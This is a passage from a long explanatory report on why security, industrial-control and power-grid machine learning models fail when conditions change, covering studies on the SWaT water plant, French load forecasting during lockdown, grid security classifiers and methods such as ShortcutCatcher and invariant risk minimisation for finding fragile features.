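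The researchers also contacted 135 of the papers' authors and received 49 replies, covering 13 of the 30 papers. Everyone who replied accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the problems, and 92% agreed that testing only in the laboratory was common in the field. Those who replied may have been more sympathetic to the criticism than those who did not.

### Do deployed products fail in the same way?

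All this evidence comes from research papers, so it may not apply to commercial security products. Jacobs and colleagues could examine only models with public code and data, and they say their cases are not representative even of the published research. They also say network operators are reluctant to deploy research models they cannot understand, so some of these models may never have protected a real network. A commercial product may have better training data, and it can combine a model with hand-written rules and human analysts.

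A feature that fails across networks can still be useful within one. In a factory where the same few machines always communicate through the same ports, a connection on a new port is a good reason for an alert. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about fixed networks and controlled industrial sites, and oppose removing such features everywhere. The operator would still need to check the detector whenever the site replaces a machine or changes its network.

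The campus experiment comes closest to a field test because it tested a finished model on new traffic from a working network. It shows that a model with a near-perfect laboratory score can fail completely on real flooding attacks. However, it covered only one research model at one university for half a day. Estimating how often commercial detectors fail would require labelled attacks from many customers' networks, including attacks the detectors missed.

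## How do models of power grids and industrial plants fail when conditions change?

Industrial plants operate more regularly than office networks. The same pumps fill the same tanks, and the same sensors report at fixed intervals for years. Two kinds of model depend on this regularity. Models that detect attacks or faults need the plant to behave as it did during training. Models that forecast demand or assess the grid need people to use electricity in familiar ways, or the lines and generators to stay as they were. A change that causes errors in one kind may not affect the other. Raising the water level in a tank can cause errors in the detector without affecting any forecast, and a lockdown can make the demand forecast wrong while every machine works normally.

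### How a detector learns what is normal

Plants have few recorded attacks, so many of them rely on anomaly detectors, which train only on normal operation. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, compared five such detectors using a common score. Each detector predicts or reconstructs the plant's readings, and the *residual* r is the gap between the actual reading and the prediction. From normal training data, the researchers calculated the average residual μ and the covariance Σ, which records how much the residuals vary and which ones vary together. The score is

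e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

For a single sensor, the score is half the square of the number of standard deviations between the residual and its usual value. An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the training scores.

Suppose a simple detector always predicts that a tank's level will be 600 mm, its average during training. The level normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and if that variation follows a bell curve, the 99% threshold is about 3.3. An operator then raises the *set point*, the level the controller aims for, to 650 mm. A reading of 650 mm scores 12.5, so nearly every reading triggers an alarm even though the plant is working as intended.

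Warmer cooling water in summer can have the same effect, as can a recalibrated sensor or a night shift that runs pumps that used to be idle overnight. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) warns that such changes can cause persistent false alarms until someone retrains the detector. In *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset for research on intrusion detection in power grids, harmless switching events also change the readings drastically for long periods.

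These detectors rely on a fragile correlation between unfamiliar readings and trouble. The correlation holds perfectly in the training data, where every legitimate reading is familiar by definition.

### What changed at the SWaT water plant

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Water passes through six stages, and 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) supply the data. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) describes the dataset. The researchers who built it recorded seven days of normal operation, then four days with 36 attacks. In one attack, they fixed a tank's level-sensor reading at 700 mm and kept the outlet pump running for 20 minutes, trying to drain the tank while the controller received a safe reading.

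SWaT is one of the two most widely used datasets in industrial intrusion detection, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of evaluation methods in that field. The system's normal behaviour changed between the training and test recordings. *DAICS* (2020) gives the example of pump P102, which stayed in one state throughout the training data, recorded in the first week, but also entered a second, equally normal state in the test data. A detector trained on the first week would have had no example of that second state.

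Kravchik and Shabtai measured such changes for every sensor and actuator. If F₁(x) is the share of training readings at or below x, and F₂(x) is the same share for the test readings, the difference is

area = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx

The measure is zero when the distributions are identical. Many SWaT inputs differed greatly between training and test data, and the researchers concluded that these inputs would cause many false alarms and had to be left out of the model. Attacks on the test days may account for some of the difference. In BATADAL, a simulated water network, all but one input had nearly the same distribution in both sets. A developer who tested only on the simulation would have had little reason to worry about drift.

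Leaving out the drifting inputs is only a partial solution. Kravchik and Shabtai recommend using the test data, when it is available, to identify these inputs, but an operator installing a detector does not yet have data from the period in which it will run. The detector also can no longer directly detect attacks on the omitted equipment.

Shi and colleagues separated drift from attacks by counting alarms only at normal moments. With a threshold set at the 99th percentile of the training scores, about 1% of normal moments should trigger an alarm. On SWaT, four of the five detectors flagged between 78.3% and 80.3% of normal moments. The fifth, GeCo, which automatically derives models of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. The measurements do not show what had physically changed in the plant.

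Most of these detectors could still tell attacks from normal operation to some extent. GDN and NSIBF, for example, had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.84. The old threshold was simply far too low for the new scores. Shi and colleagues tried replacing it with one based on recent scores, and separately tried updating μ and Σ:

| Detector | Method | Normal moments flagged | Attack moments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
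| NSIBF | Recent threshold | 3.3% | 71.1% |
| NSIBF | Updated reference | 4.7% | 40.2% |
| GDN | Recent threshold | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| GDN | Updated reference | 1.3% | 35.1% |

Changing the threshold was the better remedy for NSIBF, while GDN also needed a new reference. Neither change was needed for ranking on HAI, a testbed that combines power generation and water treatment. All five detectors separated attacks from normal operation well with the original reference, so drift of this size is not inevitable.

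### When updating hides an attack

Repeated retraining is a common response to drift, and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) recommends frequent retraining for industrial detectors. But a detector that is repeatedly retrained can learn to treat an attack as normal.

One SWaT attack lasted ten hours. Shi and colleagues tested rolling updates that refitted the reference every hour on a 12-hour window ending one hour earlier, so by the end of the attack, about nine of the window's 12 hours came from the attack. GDN's AUROC fell from 0.814 with the old reference to 0.771 with rolling updates. Pausing the updates while alarms were elevated raised it to 0.802.

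Even with these pauses, updating made detection worse when the old reference was still suitable. Of the 15 combinations of detector and dataset, eight had normal residuals that stayed near their training level, and updating lowered AUROC in all eight. GeCo had done best on SWaT with an AUROC of 0.887, and updating reduced that to 0.518, little better than guessing. In the other seven combinations, where the scores had risen persistently, updating helped in four.

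Checks based on physical laws are more durable. In a tank with straight sides, the change in level multiplied by the tank's area must equal the water that flowed in minus the water that flowed out. This holds after a new set point or a change of season. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, automatically extracted such relations from data on three water systems, and none of 25 batches of honest data failed the resulting checks. But five relations detected only 12 of the 35 SWaT attacks they counted, and nine relations detected 20. The checks work only where the plant has the necessary meters, and an attacker can pass them by falsifying the level and flow readings so that they still agree with each other.

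### Withheld attacks on a gas pipeline

Some industrial detectors train on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic, and they can fail on new kinds of attack. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus and colleagues tested three of these detectors on data from a small gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the 274,628 network packets came from attacks, which covered 35 types in seven categories. They removed one category at a time from the training data, retrained the detectors and measured recall on the missing category.

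A random forest caught 97.8% of commands that maliciously changed the system's parameters when its training data included that category, but 2.2% when it did not. For commands that switched equipment into the wrong state, the recall of a BLSTM, a type of neural network, fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision across the whole test set barely changed.

The random forest and the BLSTM still caught nearly all the unfamiliar attacks that used abnormal function codes, which specify the operation a device should perform. The third detector, a support vector machine, caught only 54.1% of them. Attacks in another category also used codes that never appeared in normal traffic, so the random forest and the BLSTM had probably learned to recognise unusual codes.

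Results for individual attacks were similar. Three attack types sent random false pressure readings. Two of them sent impossible values, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors caught each type even when it was left out of training. The third sent values mostly within the normal range, such as 7.52, and recall dropped sharply when it was left out of training. Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors had mainly learned the signatures of known attacks instead of how the pipeline normally works.

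### From a simulated plant to a real one

More recently, *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) examined whether test scores carry over from one plant to another. Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on a real facility that circulates liquid sodium, altering normal recordings from both in the same ways and scaling each change to the sensor's usual range. Each detector trained only on unaltered data from the plant where it was tested.

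He also fixed the false positive rate at 0.1%. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so this rate means about three false alarms a day. The table gives the share of altered moments that the best detector of each type flagged at that rate. The classical detectors use older statistical methods, and the neural ones are an autoencoder and a forecasting network.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulated | Classical, real | Neural, simulated | Neural, real |
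|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Declining sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Related readings moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Small set-point changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Old readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

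The neural detectors lost most of their ability to detect sensor drift, and the classical ones failed on oscillating flow. A buyer who looked only at the simulation would have overestimated both. The detectors' ranking carried over somewhat better than their detection rates, although Blakely does not claim this association is statistically significant.

The comparison slightly favours the classical family, because it takes the best of four classical methods but only two neural ones. It also cannot show that simulation caused the difference, since the two plants use different processes. Blakely took the test periods from inside the training recordings, so the comparison does not test how the detectors perform after changes over time, such as a new season or new equipment.

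One of his results shows that making a detector less sensitive to harmless changes can also make it miss false readings. A change-point detector, which measures how fast readings change, could not detect a constant false offset, and its AUROC on the real plant was 0.500. The same property should stop it from raising endless alarms after a technician recalibrates a sensor, because recalibration can also add a constant offset.

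### Why a calendar can predict electricity demand

Electricity demand depends on what people are doing, which a grid operator cannot observe directly. Forecasters use substitutes. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe a model of the type that the main French electricity provider, EDF, uses as its lead forecasting tool. In simplified form,

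demand = effect of the weekday + a × yesterday's demand + b × last week's demand + effects of temperature, time of year and long-term trend + error

The model has a separate version for each half-hour of the day, and part of each version differs by day of the week because Monday follows a quiet Sunday, while Tuesday follows a working Monday. None of the inputs records whether offices and factories are open, but the calendar indicates this as long as people keep their usual hours.

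When France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, electricity demand fell, and the daily pattern on weekdays came to resemble that of an ordinary Saturday. A forecasting model trained on data from 2012 to August 2019 kept predicting too much demand. Its weights had mostly reflected the working week, so when the researchers later adjusted it to the new data, the weight on the previous day's demand fell for working days, especially Monday, and rose for Saturday.

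The table shows the average percentage error of several versions:

| Forecast | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter with a break | Not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Every day treated as Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Changes copied from Italy | Not applicable | 4.11% | 6.09% |
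| Weighted average of all versions | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

A *Kalman filter* adjusts a model after each new observation. Here, it adjusted a multiplier on each effect in the equation. When a forecast was wrong, the filter shifted the multipliers, and it shifted them further when their current values were treated as less certain. Obst and colleagues made that uncertainty very large at the start of lockdown so that the filter would quickly move away from the old values. A filter that assumed constant multipliers had an error of 4.81% in the first month, almost the same as the original model. Adding the jump in uncertainty reduced the error to 2.79%.

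Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers also applied the changes in Italian demand to the French model. This reduced the typical error over the first two days from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. By the second period, Italian demand was recovering faster than French demand, and applying the Italian changes made the model less accurate.

The version that treated every day as a Saturday forecast poorly on its own, but including it in the weighted average reduced the error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. It underestimated demand, which offset the other versions' overestimates.

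These errors are probably lower than a grid operator would have had at the time, because the researchers used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts and knew the date of the break. EDF's experts had to correct their forecasts by hand in the first weeks.

### Solar panels and data centres

Most changes in electricity use have no clear start date. Suppose a region uses 1,000 MW at noon, and over a few years its households install solar panels that produce 150 MW in sunshine. The grid now needs to supply only 850 MW at noon on a sunny day, but a forecast based on temperature and the calendar will still be 1,000 MW. If the gap lasts four hours, it adds only 25 MW to the day's average error, so a daily average can make a large noon error look small.

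Using yesterday's demand does not solve this problem. If a cloudy day follows a sunny one, a model that repeats yesterday's figure will predict 850 MW when demand is 1,000 MW. The French model also leaves out sunshine, although it includes temperature. A forecaster could add expected sunshine and the number of installed panels, which are much closer to the cause of the change in demand.

A data centre that draws a steady 150 MW is easier to handle, because after its first day, yesterday's demand already includes it. But if the data centre cuts its use when prices rise, or starts large computing jobs at irregular hours, neither the calendar nor yesterday's demand will predict its load. ERCOT already produces separate forecasts for large flexible customers, and such forecasts can use prices and the customers' own plans.

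### When the network layout changes

Stability models assess whether the grid would survive the sudden loss of a line or generator, a task called *dynamic security assessment*. The standard method simulates the grid's physics in small time steps. To get faster answers, researchers train a classifier on many simulated cases, each labelled secure or insecure.

A simple example is two regions joined by three identical lines. Each line adds 500 MW to the power that can flow before the generators in the two regions fall out of step. The grid must survive the loss of any one line, so the safe limit is 1,000 MW, the amount the other two could carry. A classifier trained with all three lines in service will learn to classify any flow below 1,000 MW as secure.

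Now the operator takes one line out for maintenance. Losing another would leave a single line, so the safe limit drops to 500 MW. If the regions exchange 800 MW, the classifier still wrongly classifies the grid as secure. The link it had learned between flow and stability was accurate only for the original layout. Adding the number of working lines as an input would not have helped, because that number never changed in the training data.

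Real grids have too many possible layouts for training data to cover them all. A grid with 100 lines can have one line out of service in 100 ways and two in 4,950 ways. New generators also change the correct security assessment. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (2026) calls poor generalisation to changed layouts one of the main obstacles to practical use. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) says that developers must update both the classifiers and their training data as the layout changes. To reduce this work, *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (2024) proposes measuring how similar a new layout is to the old ones to decide whether new simulations and retraining are needed.

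These papers establish the difficulty in general terms, and the three-line example shows only how it arises. The size of the error on a real grid would depend on which line was out, what other routes power could take and how close the grid was to its limits.

### What stands between a model error and an outage

Grid operators expect forecast errors, so they keep reserves, which are generators or batteries that can quickly supply more power. Suppose an operator expects demand of 50,000 MW and holds 3,000 MW in reserve. An error of 4.83%, the French average in the first month of lockdown, would be 2,415 MW. If demand is lower than expected, the operator has paid for generation it does not need. If demand is higher, meeting it leaves only 585 MW in reserve. If a 1,000 MW power station then failed in the same hour, the grid would be 415 MW short. The operator would need imports or voluntary cuts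 in demand to avoid disconnecting customers.

During the lockdown, the models mostly predicted too much demand, which is the first kind of error. Obst and colleagues still describe such errors as a threat to the grid's proper functioning as well as an expense.

To assess grid stability, an operator can use a fast classifier to choose cases and a physical simulation to check them. In the French grid study in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, 25% of security assessments identified inaccurate predictions by the machine learning model. This may not be the model's overall error rate, since the assessments may have concentrated on doubtful cases. If the simulation checks only the cases that the classifier calls dangerous, it will miss any dangerous case that the classifier calls safe. With one line out for maintenance, the classifier would still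 call the 800 MW flow safe, so the simulation would never check it.

Protective relays work without any forecast or classifier. A relay measures the current or voltage at its own location and disconnects a line or machine within a fraction of a second if the values are dangerous. This prevents damage to equipment, but it can cut off customers or push more power onto neighbouring lines.

Plants have similar protection. An intrusion detector normally only monitors the plant, so a wrong alarm does not open a valve unless the detector is connected to the controls. A missed attack may still trip a limit alarm. But Blakely designed many of his disturbances to stay within each sensor's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would miss them. In the SWaT attack on the tank, any safeguard that used the falsified level sensor would have received the same safe reading as the controller, though a separate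 float switch could have stopped the pump.

Human operators are the remaining check on these models' errors. ERCOT says its operators make the decisions, using machine learning for recommendations. This check weakens when a detector flags four out of five normal moments, because the alarm for a real attack then looks like all the false ones.

None of these studies reports an outage caused by a machine learning model, but this is only weak reassurance because they used recordings, testbeds and simulations and did not investigate outages. To trace an outage to a model, investigators would need a record of its output, and they would need to know what the operators did in response and what they would have done without it.

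## How can fragile features be found before deployment, and should they be removed?

A fragile feature causes most of its harm after a model is deployed, but developers can often find it earlier with data they already have. They need several tests because no single test catches every fragile feature. Removing a fragile feature is not always the best response.

### A sequence of tests

A developer can start by splitting the training and test data by time, site and source instead of at random. In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest to recognise what kind of service, such as video or email, was passing through a VPN. Its F1 score was 88.0% with a random split, but 53.9% when the test connections came later than the training connections. Splits by site or source expose reliance on local details, such as one bank's application form or one laboratory's recording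 equipment. But no split can expose a fragile correlation that holds throughout the data. A lower score also doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because the new site may have harder cases.

The next step is to train a small model on each feature alone. If browser version separates fraud from genuine payments well, somebody should be able to explain why. It helps to repeat this test in every environment, because a feature with an AUROC of 0.80 at one bank and 0.45 at another has changed direction, which is a much stronger warning than a high score at one bank. The test misses features that predict fraud only in combination, such as a card's country and a delivery country that differ.

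Developers can then remove features in groups and retrain. Thirty features have more than a billion possible subsets, too many to test, so developers have to choose the groups themselves, such as all features derived from the browser or all those derived from the network address. They also need to test the retrained model in a second environment, because its score in the first may barely change, as in Atif and Ali's intrusion tests. If removing a group lowers the score in both environments, the group carried useful information, but it could still fail after a change that neither environment has undergone.

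Another test changes an incidental feature and keeps everything else the same, as researchers did when they added silence to speech recordings. Suppose a bank takes 10,000 genuine payments, of which its model flags ten, and replaces the browser version in each with the newest one. If the model now flags 400, a browser update could multiply false alarms by forty. This test can imitate a change that has not happened yet, and it needs no new labels. But someone has to think of the change, and careless edits can create impossible payments, such as a new browser on a phone too old to run it. Grid operators have the advantage that they can check the classifier's answer directly, because the simulator in which they remove a line also calculates whether the altered grid would be secure.

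Finally, the developer compares the finished model's scores across environments, using the same threshold in each. Recall and false positive rate are better for this than precision, which changes with the base rate. Small samples make the comparison less reliable. If a bank has 160 frauds and the model catches 80% of them, the standard error of that recall is about three percentage points, so a five-point difference between two such banks could easily be chance. Similar scores are reassuring only if the environments differ in the feature that might fail. If customers at ten banks all used the same old browser, similar scores across those banks would not show whether the model would still work when customers switched to a new one.

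### How ShortcutCatcher automates the search

ShortcutCatcher combines several of these tests. It needs a large training set and a verification set, which is about a tenth of the size and comes from a different period or network. It looks for features that are important to the model in training but whose removal makes it more accurate on the verification set. The procedure is:

1. Train a model on the training set with every available feature.
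2. Use an explanation tool to rank the features by how much the model relies on them, and take the top five.
3. Remove each of the five in turn, retrain the model, and measure its accuracy on the verification set.
4. Permanently delete the feature whose removal gave the best result.
5. Repeat until no features remain, then keep the version that did best on the verification set.
6. Test that version on a third set, the check set, which played no part in the choice.

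Zhao and colleagues tried this on four public datasets of encrypted traffic, using only packet headers. They imitated a later deployment on a different network by taking later data, replacing the IP addresses and shifting the timestamps. The table gives F1 scores for a random forest, averaged equally over the classes.

| What the model identifies | Test from the training period | Check set, all features | Check set, after removal |
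|---|---|---|---|
| 6 types of service over a VPN | 53.9% | 11.4% | 36.4% |
| 27 apps, recorded a month apart | 66.5% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| 25 apps, old and new versions | 70.5% | 16.6% | 28.5% |
| 120 websites | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.5% |

The VPN score more than tripled to 36.4%, which is still poor. Zhao and colleagues think the final scores realistically measure how hard the task is without the shortcuts.

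The search also found a clue that other researchers had missed in the checksum, a number each packet carries for detecting transmission errors. In the two app datasets, a setting on the recording devices gave all the packets in a connection the same checksum, so it worked like a serial number for the connection. Because the datasets' creators recorded one app after another, this number helped reveal the app. An expert who deleted only addresses and timestamps would have left it in. One feature that remained after the search was the length of the fourth packet, which plausibly depends on the app's design.

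The results for IP addresses are less impressive because Zhao and colleagues had randomised the addresses themselves, a circularity they acknowledge. On later, unaltered data, removal raised the two app scores by only 3.5 and 1.1 percentage points and did not help with the websites, but the VPN score rose from 11.0% to 43.7%. The method also did not help one of the neural networks on the altered VPN data, where its score went from 21.2% to 21.1%.

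Chance may affect which features the search deletes, because the procedure picks the best of many noisy measurements. The VPN verification set had only 60 connections, so an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The check set guards against this, but it had the same kind of alterations as the verification set, so it cannot show how the model would do on a third network. Removing one feature at a time can also miss pairs of fields that carry the same clue, since deleting either one alone may not change the accuracy.

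A full search of one app dataset took 86 rounds and about two and a half hours on one machine. For a bank, getting labelled cases from the new environment would be harder. Zhao and colleagues found that four to ten examples per class could be enough on one dataset, though results with four varied a lot between samples. Fraud detection would probably need more examples, because each signal is weaker.

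### What explanation tools miss

ShortcutCatcher uses explanation tools only to suggest candidates. Many intrusion-detection studies stop at the list of important features, but Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US doubt that such lists are useful. In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, they tested two common tools, SHAP and permutation importance. SHAP divides each prediction among the features by estimating what each one adds. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model does.

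The two tools usually gave different lists, and the lists also changed with the training settings, such as the method used to adjust the model's weights. Correlated features were another cause of contradictory results. If operating system and browser carry nearly the same information, shuffling one may barely reduce the model's performance because the model still has the other, so both can look unimportant.

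Subasi and colleagues conclude that such explanations have no tangible use in security work. They recommend decision trees, which people can read directly and which did as well as a neural network on their two datasets. One of those datasets comes from CIC-DDoS2019, where destination port is a strong shortcut, so the trees may have done well by relying on the port, though a person reading the tree could see that it did.

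Their conclusion seems too strong. Underspecification means that two equally accurate models can rely on different features, in which case their feature lists should differ. Even an unreliable list can be useful if somebody tests each suspect feature by removing or changing it, as Jacobs and colleagues did after using Trustee to produce a readable decision tree.

Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, planted shortcuts in training images to see whether explanation tools would reveal them. The class was given away by a slight colour tint, a lens effect, specks of dust or a faint sensor pattern. On chest X-rays with three classes, training with any one of these cut accuracy on unaltered images from 93.7% to between 33% and 36%, about the same as guessing.

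The researchers then used four tools that draw heatmaps showing which parts of an image influence a model. They measured how much each damaged model's heatmaps differed from those of a clean model. For comparison, they measured the difference between the heatmaps of two clean models.

| Tool | Two clean models | Colour tint | Lens effect | Dust | Sensor pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 7.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 15.9 |
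| Saliency maps | 9.7 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Three of the tools clearly reacted to the sensor pattern. None clearly reacted to the tint or the lens effect, although both had ruined the model. Müller and colleagues write in their abstract that even simple shortcuts are difficult to detect, but they conclude that the tools can indicate them. The table supports the first statement for the tint and the lens effect, and the second for the sensor pattern. The comparison requires a model trained on clean data, which a company with a suspect dataset does not have. The experiment covered only images, so it is indirect evidence about tabular payment data.

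### Training a model to ignore unstable links

Some methods try to prevent the problem during training. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a way of summarising the inputs that allows one classifier to be the best choice in every environment. If Φ is the summary, w is the classifier and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

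minimise Σ Rₑ(w, Φ) over all environments, where w must also minimise Rₑ(w, Φ) in each environment separately

Suppose 4% of payments from new devices are fraudulent at one bank and 1% at another. No single estimate of the fraud rate fits both banks, so invariant risk minimization (IRM) favors dropping the new-device feature. If 38% of payments to reported accounts are fraudulent at both banks, IRM can keep the reported-account feature.

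This condition is so strict that IRM would treat a warning sign as unstable even if only the base rate of fraud differed between two banks. For example, a sign might be 60 times as common in frauds as in genuine payments at both banks. If 1% of payments at the first bank are fraudulent, a payment with the sign has a 38% chance of being fraud. If 0.5% of payments at the second bank are fraudulent, the chance there is 23%.

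Worst-group training, or *Group DRO*, divides the training cases into groups and concentrates on the one where the model does worst:

minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

Suppose frauds without a data-centre address form one of the groups. They might be only 0.2% of all payments, so ordinary training can leave their loss high with little effect on the average. Worst-group training minimises the highest group loss, so the loss on these frauds counts in full whenever it is the highest.

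Worst-group training can distort predicted probabilities when the groups are defined by outcome and the inputs only partly predict that outcome. For example, if a model had no useful inputs and the two groups were frauds and genuine payments, worst-group training with log loss would give every payment a 50% chance of being fraud, since any other estimate increases the loss for one of the groups. The bank would have to correct these probabilities before using them. Grouping by bank or by month avoids this problem, but may not separate the cases where a shortcut fails from those where it works.

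Delzer and Bender point out that many methods, including Group DRO, need group labels, which people rarely have for images. Payment data often already has a column for browser or address type, so creating the groups is easy once somebody knows which feature to worry about. In Delzer and Bender's image tests, the most consistent method created slightly altered pictures to break the link between the shortcut and the label, then added them to the training data.

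Specialised training methods have had disappointing results on tabular data. Gardner and colleagues (2023) found that none systematically beat ordinary training on their benchmark, TableShift. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested IRM and four related methods on eight tasks. None improved on ordinary models trained on features that plausibly cause the outcome, and those models did no better than ordinary models trained on every available feature.

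### Do causal features work better in new settings?

The argument for causal features is that they should remain useful when other things change. Suppose the outcome depends on its direct causes, plus some noise:

y = f(causes) + noise

If someone changes the inputs but not the mechanism that produces y from its causes, the probability of y given its causes stays the same. Under these assumptions, a model built on all the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case loss, however large the changes to the inputs. After a mild change, however, a model that also uses other features may do much better.

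Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had separate domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. Using published research and expert advice, they labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected the feature. A wider set also included features that might be causes. For diabetes, four of the 25 features were labelled causal and 17 were in the wider set.

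The main comparison covered about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the original and the new domains. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less in the new domain than the accuracy of models using only causal features. The causal model had the smaller fall in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, where it simply predicted the more common outcome.

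In the five tasks with features that are consequences of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. The researchers also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions all came from a task about predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

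However, the comparison was rather uneven. For hospital deaths, the causal set had only five of the 7,491 features. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome. Such a model may perform worse because it has too little information, even if its features are stable.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They argue that the study shows that the theory's assumptions failed in these datasets. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had the biggest changes in their link to the outcome, while the links for many non-causal features barely changed. A true causal mechanism should not change like that, so either the labels were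 wrong or some unmeasured factor affected the outcome. Nastl and Hardt largely agree, since they say that their results do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which causal features win. In simplified form, it is

y = ax + sbr + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a non-causal one, and s is 1 in training. When s stays at 1, a model with both features does better. When s becomes −1, so that the link with r reverses, the model with x alone does better. (The formula calculates y from r, which makes r look like a cause too. The simulation therefore shows that stable features beat unstable ones, whatever their causal status.)

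The same formula shows how large the change has to be. If x and r are independent and r has an average of zero and a variance of 1, the model with x alone has an average squared error of s²b² plus the noise. The model with both has an error of (1 − s)²b² plus the noise. The second error is smaller when s is above one half, so leaving r out reduces the error only if the link with r loses more than half its strength. This fits Nastl and Hardt's simulations, in which causal features performed better only after a strong shift.

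None of the 16 tasks involved anyone trying to evade a model. Fraudsters and intruders can deliberately reverse the link between a feature and the outcome, so strong shifts may be more common in fraud detection and critical infrastructure. But allowing only causal features would work poorly in these fields, because it would also exclude symptoms that remain reliable, such as the vibration of a worn bearing.

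### Remove it, limit it, pair it or keep retraining?

It makes more sense to remove leaked information and data-collection artefacts than real but temporary clues, which are still useful to the bank. In ShortcutCatcher's tests, deleting features worked better than adding noise to them or shuffling their values.

A developer can instead limit how much the feature affects the score. In a points-based fraud model, an unusual browser could add a few points but never trigger a block by itself. For neural networks, *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) proposes a method that does not require anyone to name the shortcut. The method looks for internal patterns shared by cases that belong to different classes but receive the same prediction. It then retrains only the network's last layer, so that those patterns no longer produce confident correct answers by themselves. It needs held-out data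 with enough mistakes that reveal shortcuts, and it does not apply directly to the decision trees that many fraud teams use.

A third possibility is to pair the feature with one that is harder to fake. A fraudster can change a browser version with almost no effort, whereas opening a new payee account usually means getting past an identity check. In the earlier example, a privacy relay put data-centre addresses on 10% of genuine payments. An alert that also requires an independent sign, found on 1% of genuine payments, would flag only 0.1% of them. However, a fraudster can then avoid the alert by removing either sign, so the one that is harder to fake should also be able to raise an alert alone. In a waterworks, an odd network connection could count for more when the tank level disagrees with the measured flows. Signs that are hard to fake can become easier to fake, as happened when attackers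 began buying lists of old phone numbers.

The last choice is to keep the feature and retrain often. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the link lasts and how quickly the team can respond. Let b be the monthly benefit of the feature while its link holds, T the number of months it holds, c the monthly loss after it breaks, and d the number of months until the team fixes the model. Compared with leaving the feature out, keeping it pays if

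b × T > c × d

Suppose the feature saves €50,000 a month while it works and costs €200,000 a month after it fails. The link has to last more than a year if a fix takes three months, but only two months if a fix takes two weeks. A load forecaster, who learns of errors quickly, can therefore justify using more fragile features than a fraud team. Retraining may take only hours, so much of d can be the time it takes to notice that the link has broken.

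## How can failure be noticed while a model is in use?

Supervisors expect banks to keep checking a model after launch, but a bank can't measure precision or recall until it learns which payments were fraudulent. *Label delay* is the time between a model's decision and confirmation of whether it was right. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, an investigator may settle a case within minutes or days, while customer reports take days or weeks. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of one to six months. A company may never learn of an intrusion that its detector missed.

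### Late labels and missing labels

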